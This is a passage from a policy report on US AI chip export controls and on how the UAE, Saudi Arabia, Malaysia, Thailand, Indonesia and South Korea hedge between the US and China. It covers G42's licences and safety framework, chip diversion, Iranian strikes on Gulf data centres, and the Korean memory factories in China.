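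The two buildings account for 4 percent of the planned capacity. Just Security estimates that 35,000 of the chips would fill a 100 MW data centre, so the chips covered by G42's 2025 licence would fill half of the two buildings' capacity.

On July 10, 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE into the same export-control group as many of America's closest allies. It kept the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempted three sets of buyers: Emirati government agencies, eight American companies and their subsidiaries, and G42 with its subsidiary Core42. The eight companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) notes that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has this status.

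### What the UAE agreed to

The exclusivity condition applies more to G42, the UAE's main AI company, than to the Emirati state, which has in effect kept its ties with Beijing. The published summary of the 2025 agreement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, covers security standards, investment and a joint working group, but does not mention China. The explicit demands came through Microsoft's contract and through pressure on G42. Just Security found that the UAE offered no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia in return for the July 2026 rule.

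Washington has since asked G42 for more than distance from China. The July exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, and they will have to apply for approval again unless they have become American companies by then. In September 2026, The Next Web reported, citing Bloomberg, that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The article argues that export control is now about who owns the company holding the chips, and that G42 has received only temporary permission in return for each concession. Just Security instead calls the July rule a remarkable victory for the UAE. Both descriptions fit, because the UAE government's exemption, unlike G42's, has no expiry date.

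The 2025 agreement also reserves the campus's compute for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers, and in it the two governments promised to tighten identity checks on customers. The July exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors. An Emirati state company that wants its own advanced chips must therefore get a licence or approval, or rent compute from a provider that has one.

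The security requirements are called the Regulated Technology Environment, a set of physical and digital controls for Emirati organisations that hold American chips. The checks are regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments, according to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE.

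In February 2026, G42 announced plans to go further by verifying where each regulated chip is, who controls it and what it is doing, and by using cryptography to track the work its clusters perform. Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, calling the approach potentially "unprecedented". Outsiders would need the audit results to know how well any of this works.

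The July rule weakened one of these checks. The 2025 licences came with security and reporting conditions that BIS monitored, and buyers who no longer need a licence are no longer bound by them. Just Security also concluded that the limits on remote access by Chinese customers had lapsed, because they were licence conditions too. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented compute should close much of that gap. The 2027 deadline may be the stronger check on G42, which knows that BIS will review its record within months.

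The remaining term is investment. The White House said in May 2025 that the UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. This was part of a wider pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes that investment as driven by AI and technology. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly approved chip sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil such pledges.

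Just Security also reports that, before the approvals, Sheikh Tahnoon bought a stake worth about $500 million in a cryptocurrency company founded by relatives of Trump and of his envoy Steve Witkoff. A minority staff report from the Senate Banking Committee sets out a timeline of Emirati crypto deals and favourable American decisions, though a timeline cannot show that the deals caused the decisions. Even so, the UAE is a poor guide for countries that can offer only distance from China, because it had much else to offer, including support for the American war against Iran, which the July rule cites as a reason for the change.

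### The American programme for exporting complete AI systems

Washington has tried to standardize such deals. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign buyers. A package must include chips and servers, cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and other export finance. The program's stated aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

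The programme responds to Chinese suppliers' advantage with buyers who want to get everything from one place at a low price. Huawei can sell chips, servers, networks and cloud services together, and the models are free. No single American company sells the whole range this way, so an American package needs a consortium.

Bundling matters to a hedging state because hedging works best when a government can choose a different supplier for each layer, for example by running a Chinese model on American chips. A package fills every layer at once, and its financing gives the buyer a reason not to replace any of them. The owner of an American-built data centre can still download a Chinese model later, unless the contract forbids it.

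The Gulf deals began before the programme and did not go through it, but they have most of the same elements. When the Commerce Department approved the chips for G42 and Humain, it said it would continue to support exports of the American "technology stack" to both countries. The Emirati ambassador promised to help spread American technology "in the UAE and beyond". If G42 does so, the UAE will have moved from buying both American and Chinese technology to distributing American technology.

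### Saudi Arabia's looser arrangement

Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced its deal with Nvidia in May 2025, the same week the Abu Dhabi campus was announced. The first order was for 18,000 GB300 chips. Humain's ambitions have since grown. The Middle East Institute puts Humain's target at 1.9 GW by 2030, while *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports plans for more than 6 GW, for which Humain hopes to raise an initial $2.5 billion.

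That sum would pay for only a small part of 6 GW. Stan, a journalist at The Next Web, puts the cost of the Emirati project at $30 billion, twelve times that sum. Just Security found few specifics behind Humain's plans and noted that, even before the war with Iran, Saudi officials had begun to stress applications over training new models. American companies are entering the Saudi market on a modest scale. Amazon, for example, plans up to 50 MW in the kingdom's first "AI Zone" by 2028.

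In September 2026, Humain unveiled a platform built on a Chinese open model. Running Chinese software on American hardware brings Saudi Arabia closer than the UAE to textbook hedging. The hedge is easy to make and reverse, because American chip rules do not prevent it and Humain can switch to another model without replacing its data centres.

Saudi Arabia has not won the exemptions that the UAE has, so Humain still needs a licence for advanced chips. The UAE has waited longer and done more for the United States in the war, so its better treatment does not show that Washington rewards states in proportion to their distance from China. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to demand the same treatment and doubts that a rule favouring one of the three can last.

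### What Chinese companies still sell in the Gulf

The UAE still has some AI ties with China, although DW, citing the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, reports that it severed them all in 2023. Alibaba opened a second cloud data centre in Dubai in October 2025, and Chinese equipment remains common in the region's telephone networks. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei has run a cloud region in Riyadh since 2023, and the state oil company, Aramco, said in early 2025 that it was using models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

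Even G42 has used Chinese models. In September 2025, it and Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5. American pressure on G42 had concerned hardware, investment and access to chips, not downloaded model weights.

Chinese companies have therefore lost the most strategic hardware customers but kept much of the market for cloud services and models. The American licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent limits what their clouds can offer. A Saudi or Emirati customer who wants the fastest chips must use an American provider or a local company that Washington has approved.

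### Whether the deals changed the race

American developers have gained some compute in the Gulf, though much less than the announcements suggest. At Just Security's ratio of chips per megawatt, the first 200 MW would hold about 70,000 GB300s, two and a half times as many chips as Japan's Noetra plans for its cluster. The $30 billion Emirati project, spread over several years, is about 4 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are likely to spend in 2026 alone.

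Many of those chips would have gone to American data centres anyway, unless the Gulf had electricity to spare or could build faster. The UAE was slightly faster before the war, taking about 22 months on average to connect a 100 MW data centre, by Just Security's estimate, compared with two years in the United States.

Gulf money may matter more than Gulf sites because developers can spend it wherever they can build fastest. Fattah and colleagues report that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, raised $49 billion in July 2026 for one of the largest funds ever devoted to AI deals. State-backed investors from the region are also significant backers of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the chip agreements have sped up American AI, they most likely did so through this investment, although Gulf funds had strong commercial reasons to invest even without an agreement.

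It is harder to show that the deals denied compute to China. Huawei lost revenue and influence when G42 removed its equipment, but Chinese developers did not lose any chips. If Huawei cannot make enough AI processors for its home market, each one it fails to sell in Abu Dhabi is available to a developer in China. The limits on renting do deny compute, since Chinese companies might otherwise have trained models on the campus. The size of that effect depends on how much compute they would have rented, which nobody can observe.

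On balance, the deals probably widened the American lead slightly. A wider lead lowers the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model but raises it in Fudenberg and Koh's. Either effect must be small at 200 MW but would be much larger at 5 GW.

Theft of model weights could reverse this, because someone who copies a frontier model's weights gets the finished product at once, while someone who diverts chips still has to train a model on them. Just Security argues that the July rule made weights in the Gulf harder to protect, because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority there. The old missile-technology allegation, if true, would show that sensitive technology once passed through G42 to Huawei. But American companies will run most of the campus and have strong reasons to guard their own models. The size of the risk will depend on whether they store the weights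 of their best models in Abu Dhabi or only those of models they already sell to the public.

### Missiles and data centres

The war between the United States and Iran turned an abstract worry about overseas data centres into a practical one. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that Iran's targets in the first days of March 2026 included two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Drones damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, that month. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iran said it had hit two Amazon sites in Bahrain with missiles, and satellite images showed damage. In September, Amazon was still advising customers to avoid the affected parts of its network.

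Iran chose these targets deliberately. Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry* reports that Iran justified the attacks by citing American support for the region's AI sector. In April, its armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a target and showed it on a map beside Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American aircraft. Gulf governments had hoped that hosting American AI would give Washington a stronger reason to defend them, but it also gave Iran a reason to attack them.

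Planners in the UAE now want to replace the single campus with a network of smaller, fortified sites, according to a Reuters report described in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). They have discussed air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, with the most sensitive military work inside mountains. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan or what it would cost. Khazna has since finished the first two buildings on the original site.

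Walls and blast panels are fairly cheap. Integrated Security Systems, which sells them, told Fattah and colleagues that such measures add about 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data centre. This excludes air defences and tunnels. Just Security separately assumed a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment each year. Under these assumptions, which it calls relatively conservative, a data centre in the UAE is likely to earn less than one in the United States.

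The Middle East Institute thinks Iran failed to scare investors away, because the Gulf's advantages have not changed. Khazna says it has seen no slowdown in demand, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. The building work supports them up to a point, but a project already under construction is a weak test of confidence, and whether the next few gigawatts get built will be a better one. Winston Ma, an AI investor and professor at New York University, expects American cloud companies to spread their data centres across more regions, and warns that without their long-term commitments the Gulf could be left with "empty servers".

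If Ma is right, American companies will be hedging against the Gulf just when G42 has tied itself most closely to them. Strikes on data centres slightly reduce the compute America has for the AI race. They can also draw AI infrastructure that both Washington and its enemies regard as strategic into a regional war. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that such sites will attract more attention from adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

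### G42's safety framework

G42 is one of the few companies outside the United States and China with a published policy on the dangers of frontier AI. Its Frontier AI Safety Framework, released in February 2025, sets thresholds for two dangerous capabilities, helping with biological weapons and helping with cyberattacks. If a model approaches a threshold, G42 must apply stronger safeguards to its use and stronger security to its weights. The company must restrict deployment if it cannot make the model safe enough to use, and pause further development if it cannot secure the weights well enough. An internal governance board oversees the framework.

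The timing suggests that G42 published its safety framework mainly because of a summit pledge. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, G42 signed the company commitments, which required signatories to publish such a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. G42 met the deadline, and the thresholds in its framework resemble those that American developers had already adopted.

The United States may also have required the framework. Microsoft said that its 2024 investment in G42 came with a binding agreement that assured both governments AI would be developed securely and responsibly. But the publicly known American demands cover Chinese equipment, the location of chips and access to them. None requires tests for biological or cyber risks, so Washington probably cared more about the parts of the framework that protect model weights from theft. G42 also had a business motive, because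 it was trying to persuade American officials and suppliers to trust it with their technology. The pledge best explains the framework's timing, and the business motive may explain why G42 signed the pledge.

The commitment to pause is more specific than most summit declarations, and an outsider could in principle recognise a breach. But G42 itself judges whether a model has reached a threshold. Its models are also well behind the frontier, so the framework has probably restricted the company little so far. The most capable systems on the Abu Dhabi campus will belong to OpenAI and other American companies, which have their own safety policies.

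The framework also did not spread between the United States and China. G42 adopted a practice that American and British institutions had developed, and by then it had cut the business ties through which it might have passed the practice on to Chinese companies. The exclusivity condition that G42 accepted in exchange for chips therefore made it less useful for carrying norms between the two powers.

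G42's chip-monitoring plan may be more useful to safety than its safety framework. Any agreement to limit the training of frontier models would need a way to show where chips are and how they are being used, which G42 says it will build. Under the current plan, the information would go to American and Emirati officials, largely to prove that no Chinese company is using the chips. The same system could support an agreement between Washington and Beijing only if China trusted the data, and China has little reason to trust a company that may soon have American owners.

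## Malaysia and its neighbours: data centres, rented compute and diverted chips

When G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers, its chief executive said the company could not work with both sides, but Malaysia has done so for about five years. American cloud companies and Chinese technology firms have both invested in Malaysia's data centres, many of them in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore, and for most of that time the government gave up little in return. The BIS rule that took effect in November 2026 threatens the Chinese part of this business, because access to American chips in Malaysia now depends on who uses them.

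### Who uses Malaysia's data centres

Malaysia approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($92.1 billion) of data-centre investment between 2021 and the middle of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that the country had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW (Mustaffa, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, 2026). That is nearly five times the planned size of the Abu Dhabi campus.

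Much of this capacity is not yet in use. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that 55 of the 117 approved projects were operating in November. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may contract for large amounts of electricity before they have the demand, because fixing the price early can be worth more than the penalty for not using the power.

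Malaysia's government reports who invests in the country, not necessarily who rents the computers. In the first nine months of 2026, the United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with about 38 billion each. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm cited by Xinhua, provides a better clue to the American share. It estimates that the big US cloud companies could move about 36 percent of their overseas capacity home, which would affect about 10 percent of Malaysia's pipeline. These figures imply that those companies account for roughly 28 percent of the pipeline.

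The Chinese share is harder to estimate. The former project manager said that operators had reserved half of the capacity in such power contracts for Chinese clients, but he was speaking anonymously about other companies' plans. Lenders' behaviour is consistent with a large Chinese share. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports banking executives as saying that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres had stalled even before BIS published its rule. Some of those lenders may just have disliked the uncertainty.

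Investment had already begun to slow. Approved investment in data centres and cloud services totalled 95.8 billion ringgit in the first half of 2026 and 123.5 billion in the first nine months. The third quarter therefore added less than 28 billion, compared with an average of almost 48 billion in each of the first two. One weak quarter may mean little when single projects are so large, but The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also reports that the industry already faced questions about financing and returns.

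### The Huawei announcement and the chip permits

A former Malaysian trade minister said the country's neutrality includes access to chips from both Nvidia and Huawei (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026, *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*). But the government has backed down when Washington objected.

In May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system built on Huawei's Ascend processors, with 3,000 of them to be in place by 2026. BIS had warned days earlier that companies using Ascend chips risked breaking American export rules. Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day, and the trade ministry then described the project as a private venture without government backing. A cluster of 3,000 Ascends would hardly have affected the balance of compute, but American officials worried about the precedent of a foreign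 government choosing a complete Chinese AI system.

In July 2025, Malaysia began to require a Strategic Trade Permit for anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips or moving them through the country. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*, a commentary on South-East Asia's position, calls this the quickest response in the region and notes that Washington was already preparing licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand. Because the permit covers only exports and transit, it gives the government no information about who is using the chips that stay in Malaysia.

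Malaysia made a broader commitment in its trade agreement with the United States, signed in October 2025. It agreed to align itself with American export controls and to keep its companies from supplying what those controls withheld. This is weaker than the exclusivity condition that G42 accepted, since Malaysia could still do business with China wherever the United States had no rule against it, although the United States can add rules.

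AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Johari told data-centre operators to follow the new American restrictions on AI chips. A week later, the United States blacklisted seven companies over suspected chip diversion, and Malaysia's investment authority began advising operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services.

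### Renting chips and diverting them

Chinese developers have obtained American compute through South-East Asia in two ways. The first is renting chips that stay in a data centre in Johor or Bangkok. The developer's engineers send code and data over the network and retrieve the trained model the same way. The second is diversion, in which the chips themselves go to a user, usually in China, who is not allowed to have them.

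For years, American export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity over a network. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a BIS opinion of January 2009, which BIS confirmed in 2014.

As of the end of 2026, the November rule greatly narrows this freedom but does not eliminate it.

| What happens | What US and Malaysian law require |
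|---|---|
| A data centre supplies a Chinese-headquartered company with compute above the "significant" threshold | A US licence; data centres that already did so have until mid-February 2027 to get one |
| A data centre supplies such a company with less than that, or only runs its shopping or social media recommendations | No US licence under the remote-access control |
| A company from outside the United States brings advanced chips into Malaysia, for any customer | A US licence |
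| Someone sends advanced American chips from Malaysia to China | A US licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse, and a Malaysian permit |

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one, according to Morrison Foerster. The control still applies after the chips are delivered, so a data centre that bought them for local customers needs a licence if it later starts selling enough compute to a Chinese company. Operators that miss the February deadline face "future export restrictions", a serious penalty for a business that has to keep buying new chips.

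It is not always clear which of the two routes a company has used. The firms that the United States blacklisted in November include Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company. Tan cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. That appears to be renting, but American and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and the blacklisting cites a "significant risk" of diversion. Morrison Foerster says the November rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements that gave Chinese companies remote access. Some companies that thought they were renting lawfully may have to argue to BIS that they were.

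### Estimates and prosecutions

In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so any total depends on guesses about how many shipments went unreported. The estimate covers every route into China, not just those through South-East Asia.

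Criminal cases show that the trade exists but are a poor guide to its size. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone to Malaysia, in transactions worth about $390 million. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 investigators looked into allegations that executives and employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, had diverted restricted servers to China. It also describes a Taiwanese investigation of the technology company Albatron that had led to detentions. Taiwan has indicted nine people over illegal exports of Nvidia's B300 to China (Tom's Hardware, *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*). The B300 is newer than the H200, which Washington now lets Chinese companies buy under licence, so the legal trade has not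 removed the reason to smuggle.

Demand in China is the main cause of chip diversion. Chen writes that buyers such as Alibaba and Tencent are willing to pay almost any price. The checks meant to prevent diversion have also been weak. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, notes that US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's own vetting. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that the grey market is growing faster than the system meant to contain it.

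### Thailand's national AI programme

In May 2026, US authorities publicly flagged a Bangkok company for allegedly helping divert billions of dollars' worth of servers with Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. According to Fulcrum, the company had ties to Thailand's national AI programme.

At $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $2 billion would buy 40,000 chips. That is more than the United States licensed for G42 in November 2025, and over a quarter of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024. If the allegation is true, their median may well be too low for more recent years.

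The case also damages the idea of sovereign AI, meaning a government's effort to control enough AI capacity that no foreign supplier can cut it off. A national programme gives a company a respectable reason to order chips in bulk, and American officials now have grounds to distrust that reason. Thailand was one of the five countries that BIS singled out for licences in November. Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reports that within days, Nvidia told Dell and Supermicro to suspend deliveries of AI servers to Thailand and its neighbours. Thai buyers with no connection to the Bangkok company also lost their supply.

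### Indonesia and the policy of joining both sides

Indonesia comes close to making hedging official doctrine, whereas most governments that hedge avoid admitting it. Since 1948 its governments have described their foreign policy as "free and active", meaning that Indonesia joins neither bloc but deals actively with both. In January 2025 it joined BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia, while applying to join the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies allied to the United States.

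Indonesia applies the same policy to AI. As of September 2026, it had not joined Pax Silica, and neither had Malaysia or Thailand. Wong and colleagues describe it as courting both American and Chinese companies with land and potential for power generation. Its largest AI project, a 360 MW campus on the island of Batam, is due to run 170,000 processors from the American company Nvidia from early 2027, about six times as many as Japan's Noetra plans. The operator, Firmus, is Australian. Its partner, DayOne, is based in Singapore but began as the overseas arm of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company.

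Those chips now need a US licence unless an American company is the end user. Indonesia could once regard the campus as one half of a balanced policy, since nothing stopped it from working with China elsewhere. Now BIS can delay or block delivery of the chips, which makes Indonesia's "free and active" foreign policy harder to maintain.

### How much the region adds to Chinese compute

Filled with Nvidia's GB300 chips, an average approved data centre project in Malaysia would have about as much raw computing power as all the AI chips Huawei could make in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. In raw speed, one GB300 equals about three of Huawei's main chips of that period, so 200,000 Huawei chips would match some 65,000 GB300s. At Just Security's ratio of chips to electricity, those would fill a data centre of a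 little under 200 MW, which is about the size of the average approved project in Malaysia.

A single large site in Johor could therefore have matched a year of Huawei's production if it were full of the newest chips and rented entirely to Chinese companies. Few sites come close to this, because much of the capacity is still unbuilt and some of it runs ordinary cloud services for social media and online shopping. Huawei has also expanded since 2025. Chip diversion looks similar in scale. If most of the 140,000 smuggled chips in Grunewald and Fist's median estimate were H100-class, they had nearly as much computing power as Huawei's output in the following year.

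Chinese companies also own many Nvidia chips that they bought legally before each round of controls, so foreign compute makes up a smaller share of their total than these comparisons suggest. Foreign compute may still matter most for training frontier models. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that training GPT-4 required about 25,000 processors and cites experts who expect the number to reach millions by 2030. A developer that can rent tens of thousands of modern chips can train a strong model now, but it would need far more to keep up for long.

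Malaysia's data centres narrowed the relative gap in compute between the United States and China if China's share of their compute was larger than its share of all the compute the two countries use. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview with the former US official Chris McGuire, argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia, which implies that China's share of the total is small. If Chinese clients used close to half of Malaysia's AI capacity, that capacity increased China's compute by a larger proportion than America's.

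The region therefore probably narrowed the gap, though nobody has good enough figures to say by how much. Chinese developers would have been close behind in any case because they are skilled at working with limited hardware.

### Washington's response

The leaks led Washington to tighten its controls on the region. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) presents Huang as a "chip diplomat" who tried to stay welcome in Washington, Taipei and Beijing while he kept selling to China. This was a corporate form of hedging, and it failed in the same month that hedging became much harder for Malaysia.

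Members of Congress want to add further export-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to Wen's *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (2026). Companies have gone beyond what the rule requires. By early December, Nvidia had told its suppliers and manufacturing partners to halt server shipments while it adapted to the new rules, according to Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments and Test Thailand’s Data Center* (2026).

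In January 2026 the United States eased its restrictions on direct H200 sales to China, which is some evidence on the other side. Officials who knew that Chinese companies were getting better chips through third countries may have seen less point in refusing to sell them weaker ones. But the easing did not cover re-exports, so it did not help the region.

This is evidence against the argument that hedging speeds up the race because the two powers bid for the hedger. Washington had offered the Emirates a deal, but it mostly threatened Malaysia and Thailand. The exemption for US-headquartered companies does favour American data centres over others, which could help fill some of the space that Chinese tenants leave. However, President Trump announced in November that he would also restrict American companies from building data centres abroad. The details are unsettled, and Kenanga does not expect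 clarity until 2027. If Trump goes ahead, Malaysia could lose American investors as well as Chinese customers because of US policy.

### The case for leaving the leak open

Some critics of export controls would say that the leak served American interests. When Alibaba rents Nvidia chips in Johor, it needs to buy fewer from Huawei. If Washington closes the route, Huawei gains customers who have no alternative, along with their money and engineering feedback. Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips also keep writing software for them, and moving that software to other chips is slow and expensive.

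Controls can also lead developers to use chips more efficiently. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, describes how DeepSeek worked around the limited bandwidth of the H800, a chip it could buy legally. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication between chips, which required programming below the level of Nvidia's usual software. They would have had less reason to do this if they had had plenty of unrestricted chips.

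The argument about Huawei's sales is weak in the short run, because Huawei has been limited by production. ICLE cites an assessment that SMIC, the company that makes China's advanced chips, could produce only tens of thousands of advanced wafers a month, though it had planned for hundreds of thousands. More orders do not help a factory that already sells everything it makes, but they would help later, once Chinese factories can expand and need assured buyers. So closing the leak probably leaves Chinese developers with less compute for the next few years and strengthens China's chip industry after that. The value of this trade-off to Washington depends on how soon it expects the race to be decided.

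### Customer checks as a possible safety rule

The American rules that come with these data centres restrict who may use the chips. BIS justifies them partly by the danger that advanced AI could help to develop weapons of mass destruction, which also worries safety researchers. But the restriction depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on whether it has tested its model. The rules therefore allow an American company to train a dangerous system in Johor without a licence but stop a careful Chinese company from training a harmless one of the same size.

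Malaysia has changed its conduct at some sacrifice, which is more than most declarations on AI achieve. But it did so to satisfy the United States in its rivalry with China. China has accepted no obligation, and Malaysia carried no proposal between the two countries.

On November 12, Malaysia announced that it was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports. Like G42's monitoring plan, such a law could produce records that help verify an agreement between the United States and China on large training runs. Malaysia might be a more acceptable record-keeper than G42 because it has not broken with either side.

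Malaysia is a long way from being able to monitor the chips. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that by December Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the American rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, and that Johari had asked Washington for the names. Part of the difficulty, according to Fulcrum, is that many Chinese technology firms own their subsidiaries through layers of holding companies in places such as the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong, and the layers change with each merger or reorganisation. Regulators in the region often cannot get current ownership records, and several lack the staff to trace them. To address safety, a monitoring law would also have to cover what customers run on the chips, and Chinese tenants may have left by the time Malaysia is able to check.

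## South Korea: supplying both sides and hosting safety talks

Malaysia's data centres run mostly on American processors, which need memory chips that come largely from South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two Korean companies that make these chips, also own large factories in China that depend on American equipment. South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States and a member of Pax Silica, so it hedges in trade far more than in security. It has twice got American and Chinese participants to accept the same text on AI, at a 2024 summit in Seoul and at a 2025 meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Gyeongju.

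### Why memory limits AI

South Korea makes about 19 percent of the world's semiconductors and over 60 percent of its memory chips, according to projections for 2025 that Tran cites. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. Most memory is either DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on, or NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, for example in a data centre's drives.

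High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked in layers and mounted beside an AI processor, with thousands of vertical connections that let the processor read it very fast. To produce each fragment of text, the processor has to read every parameter the model is using. If the model uses 100 billion parameters of one byte each, that is 100 gigabytes per fragment. Nvidia's H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second from its HBM, so it can produce at most 48 fragments a second for a single user. With ordinary server memory, at perhaps 0.3 terabytes a second, the limit would be three. Operators can serve many users with each read, but a processor without HBM would still spend most of its time waiting for data.

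HBM also limits how many AI processors anyone can build. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make it on a large scale, a new factory takes years to build, and each bit of HBM takes roughly three times as much silicon as a bit of ordinary DRAM. South Korea is therefore one of the few hedging countries that can add to the world's total compute, though Samsung and SK Hynix would be expanding for these customers even if their government had no ties with China. AI demand has brought both companies record profits, according to PBS's *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants*.

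Washington decides how much of this memory China gets. In November 2024, Fortune's *US preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* reported that new American controls would cover HBM. BIS issued the controls days later, and they apply to Korean HBM because its makers use American technology. Some Korean HBM still reaches China legally inside the H200 processors that Washington now licenses. Otherwise, South Korea sells HBM, its scarcest memory, only to the American side and sells ordinary memory to both.

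### The factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix have three large memory factories in China, none of which makes HBM. The output shares below come from Evertiq's *Samsung, SK Hynix lose US waiver on chip gear for China use* (2025).

| Factory | Product | Share of the owner's output | Upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND | 35–40% | Moving from about 200 layers to 286 |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | About 40% | Moved up one generation, from "1z" to "1a" |
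| SK Hynix, Dalian | NAND | About 20% | Moving from 192 layers to 240 |

NAND chips with more layers store more data in the same area, so a factory that cannot add layers gradually loses its market. Chip plants also need a steady supply of parts and replacement tools. American officials could therefore harm these factories by restricting equipment and parts, without ordering anyone to close them.

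### How the American waivers worked

American officials had objected to upgrades at these factories before the United States had a general rule against them. In 2021, they opposed SK Hynix's plan to equip its Wuxi factory with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced tools for printing circuits. The factory then made about half of SK Hynix's DRAM and 15 percent of the world's, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war clouds SK Hynix's plans to upgrade memory chip plant*.

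The October 2022 controls restricted many more tools, including equipment for making DRAM below 18 nanometres and NAND with 128 layers or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. BIS almost immediately gave Samsung and SK Hynix a one-year waiver, but the companies didn't know what would happen when it expired. In 2023, Pan, a reporter in Beijing, cited an industry consultancy's finding that SK Hynix had halted an upgrade at Wuxi and planned to put new capacity in South Korea.

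In October 2023, BIS replaced the temporary waiver with "validated end-user" status, which had no expiry date. Under the Federal Register's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023), the companies did not need a licence for each shipment of items needed to make NAND at Xi'an and DRAM at Wuxi, except for EUV equipment. A separate authorisation covered Dalian, which SK Hynix was buying from Intel.

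BIS's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023) lists the conditions attached to the status: civilian use only, prior American approval of customers, and requirements to protect technology and keep records. Washington therefore knew a good deal about what the factories made and for whom.

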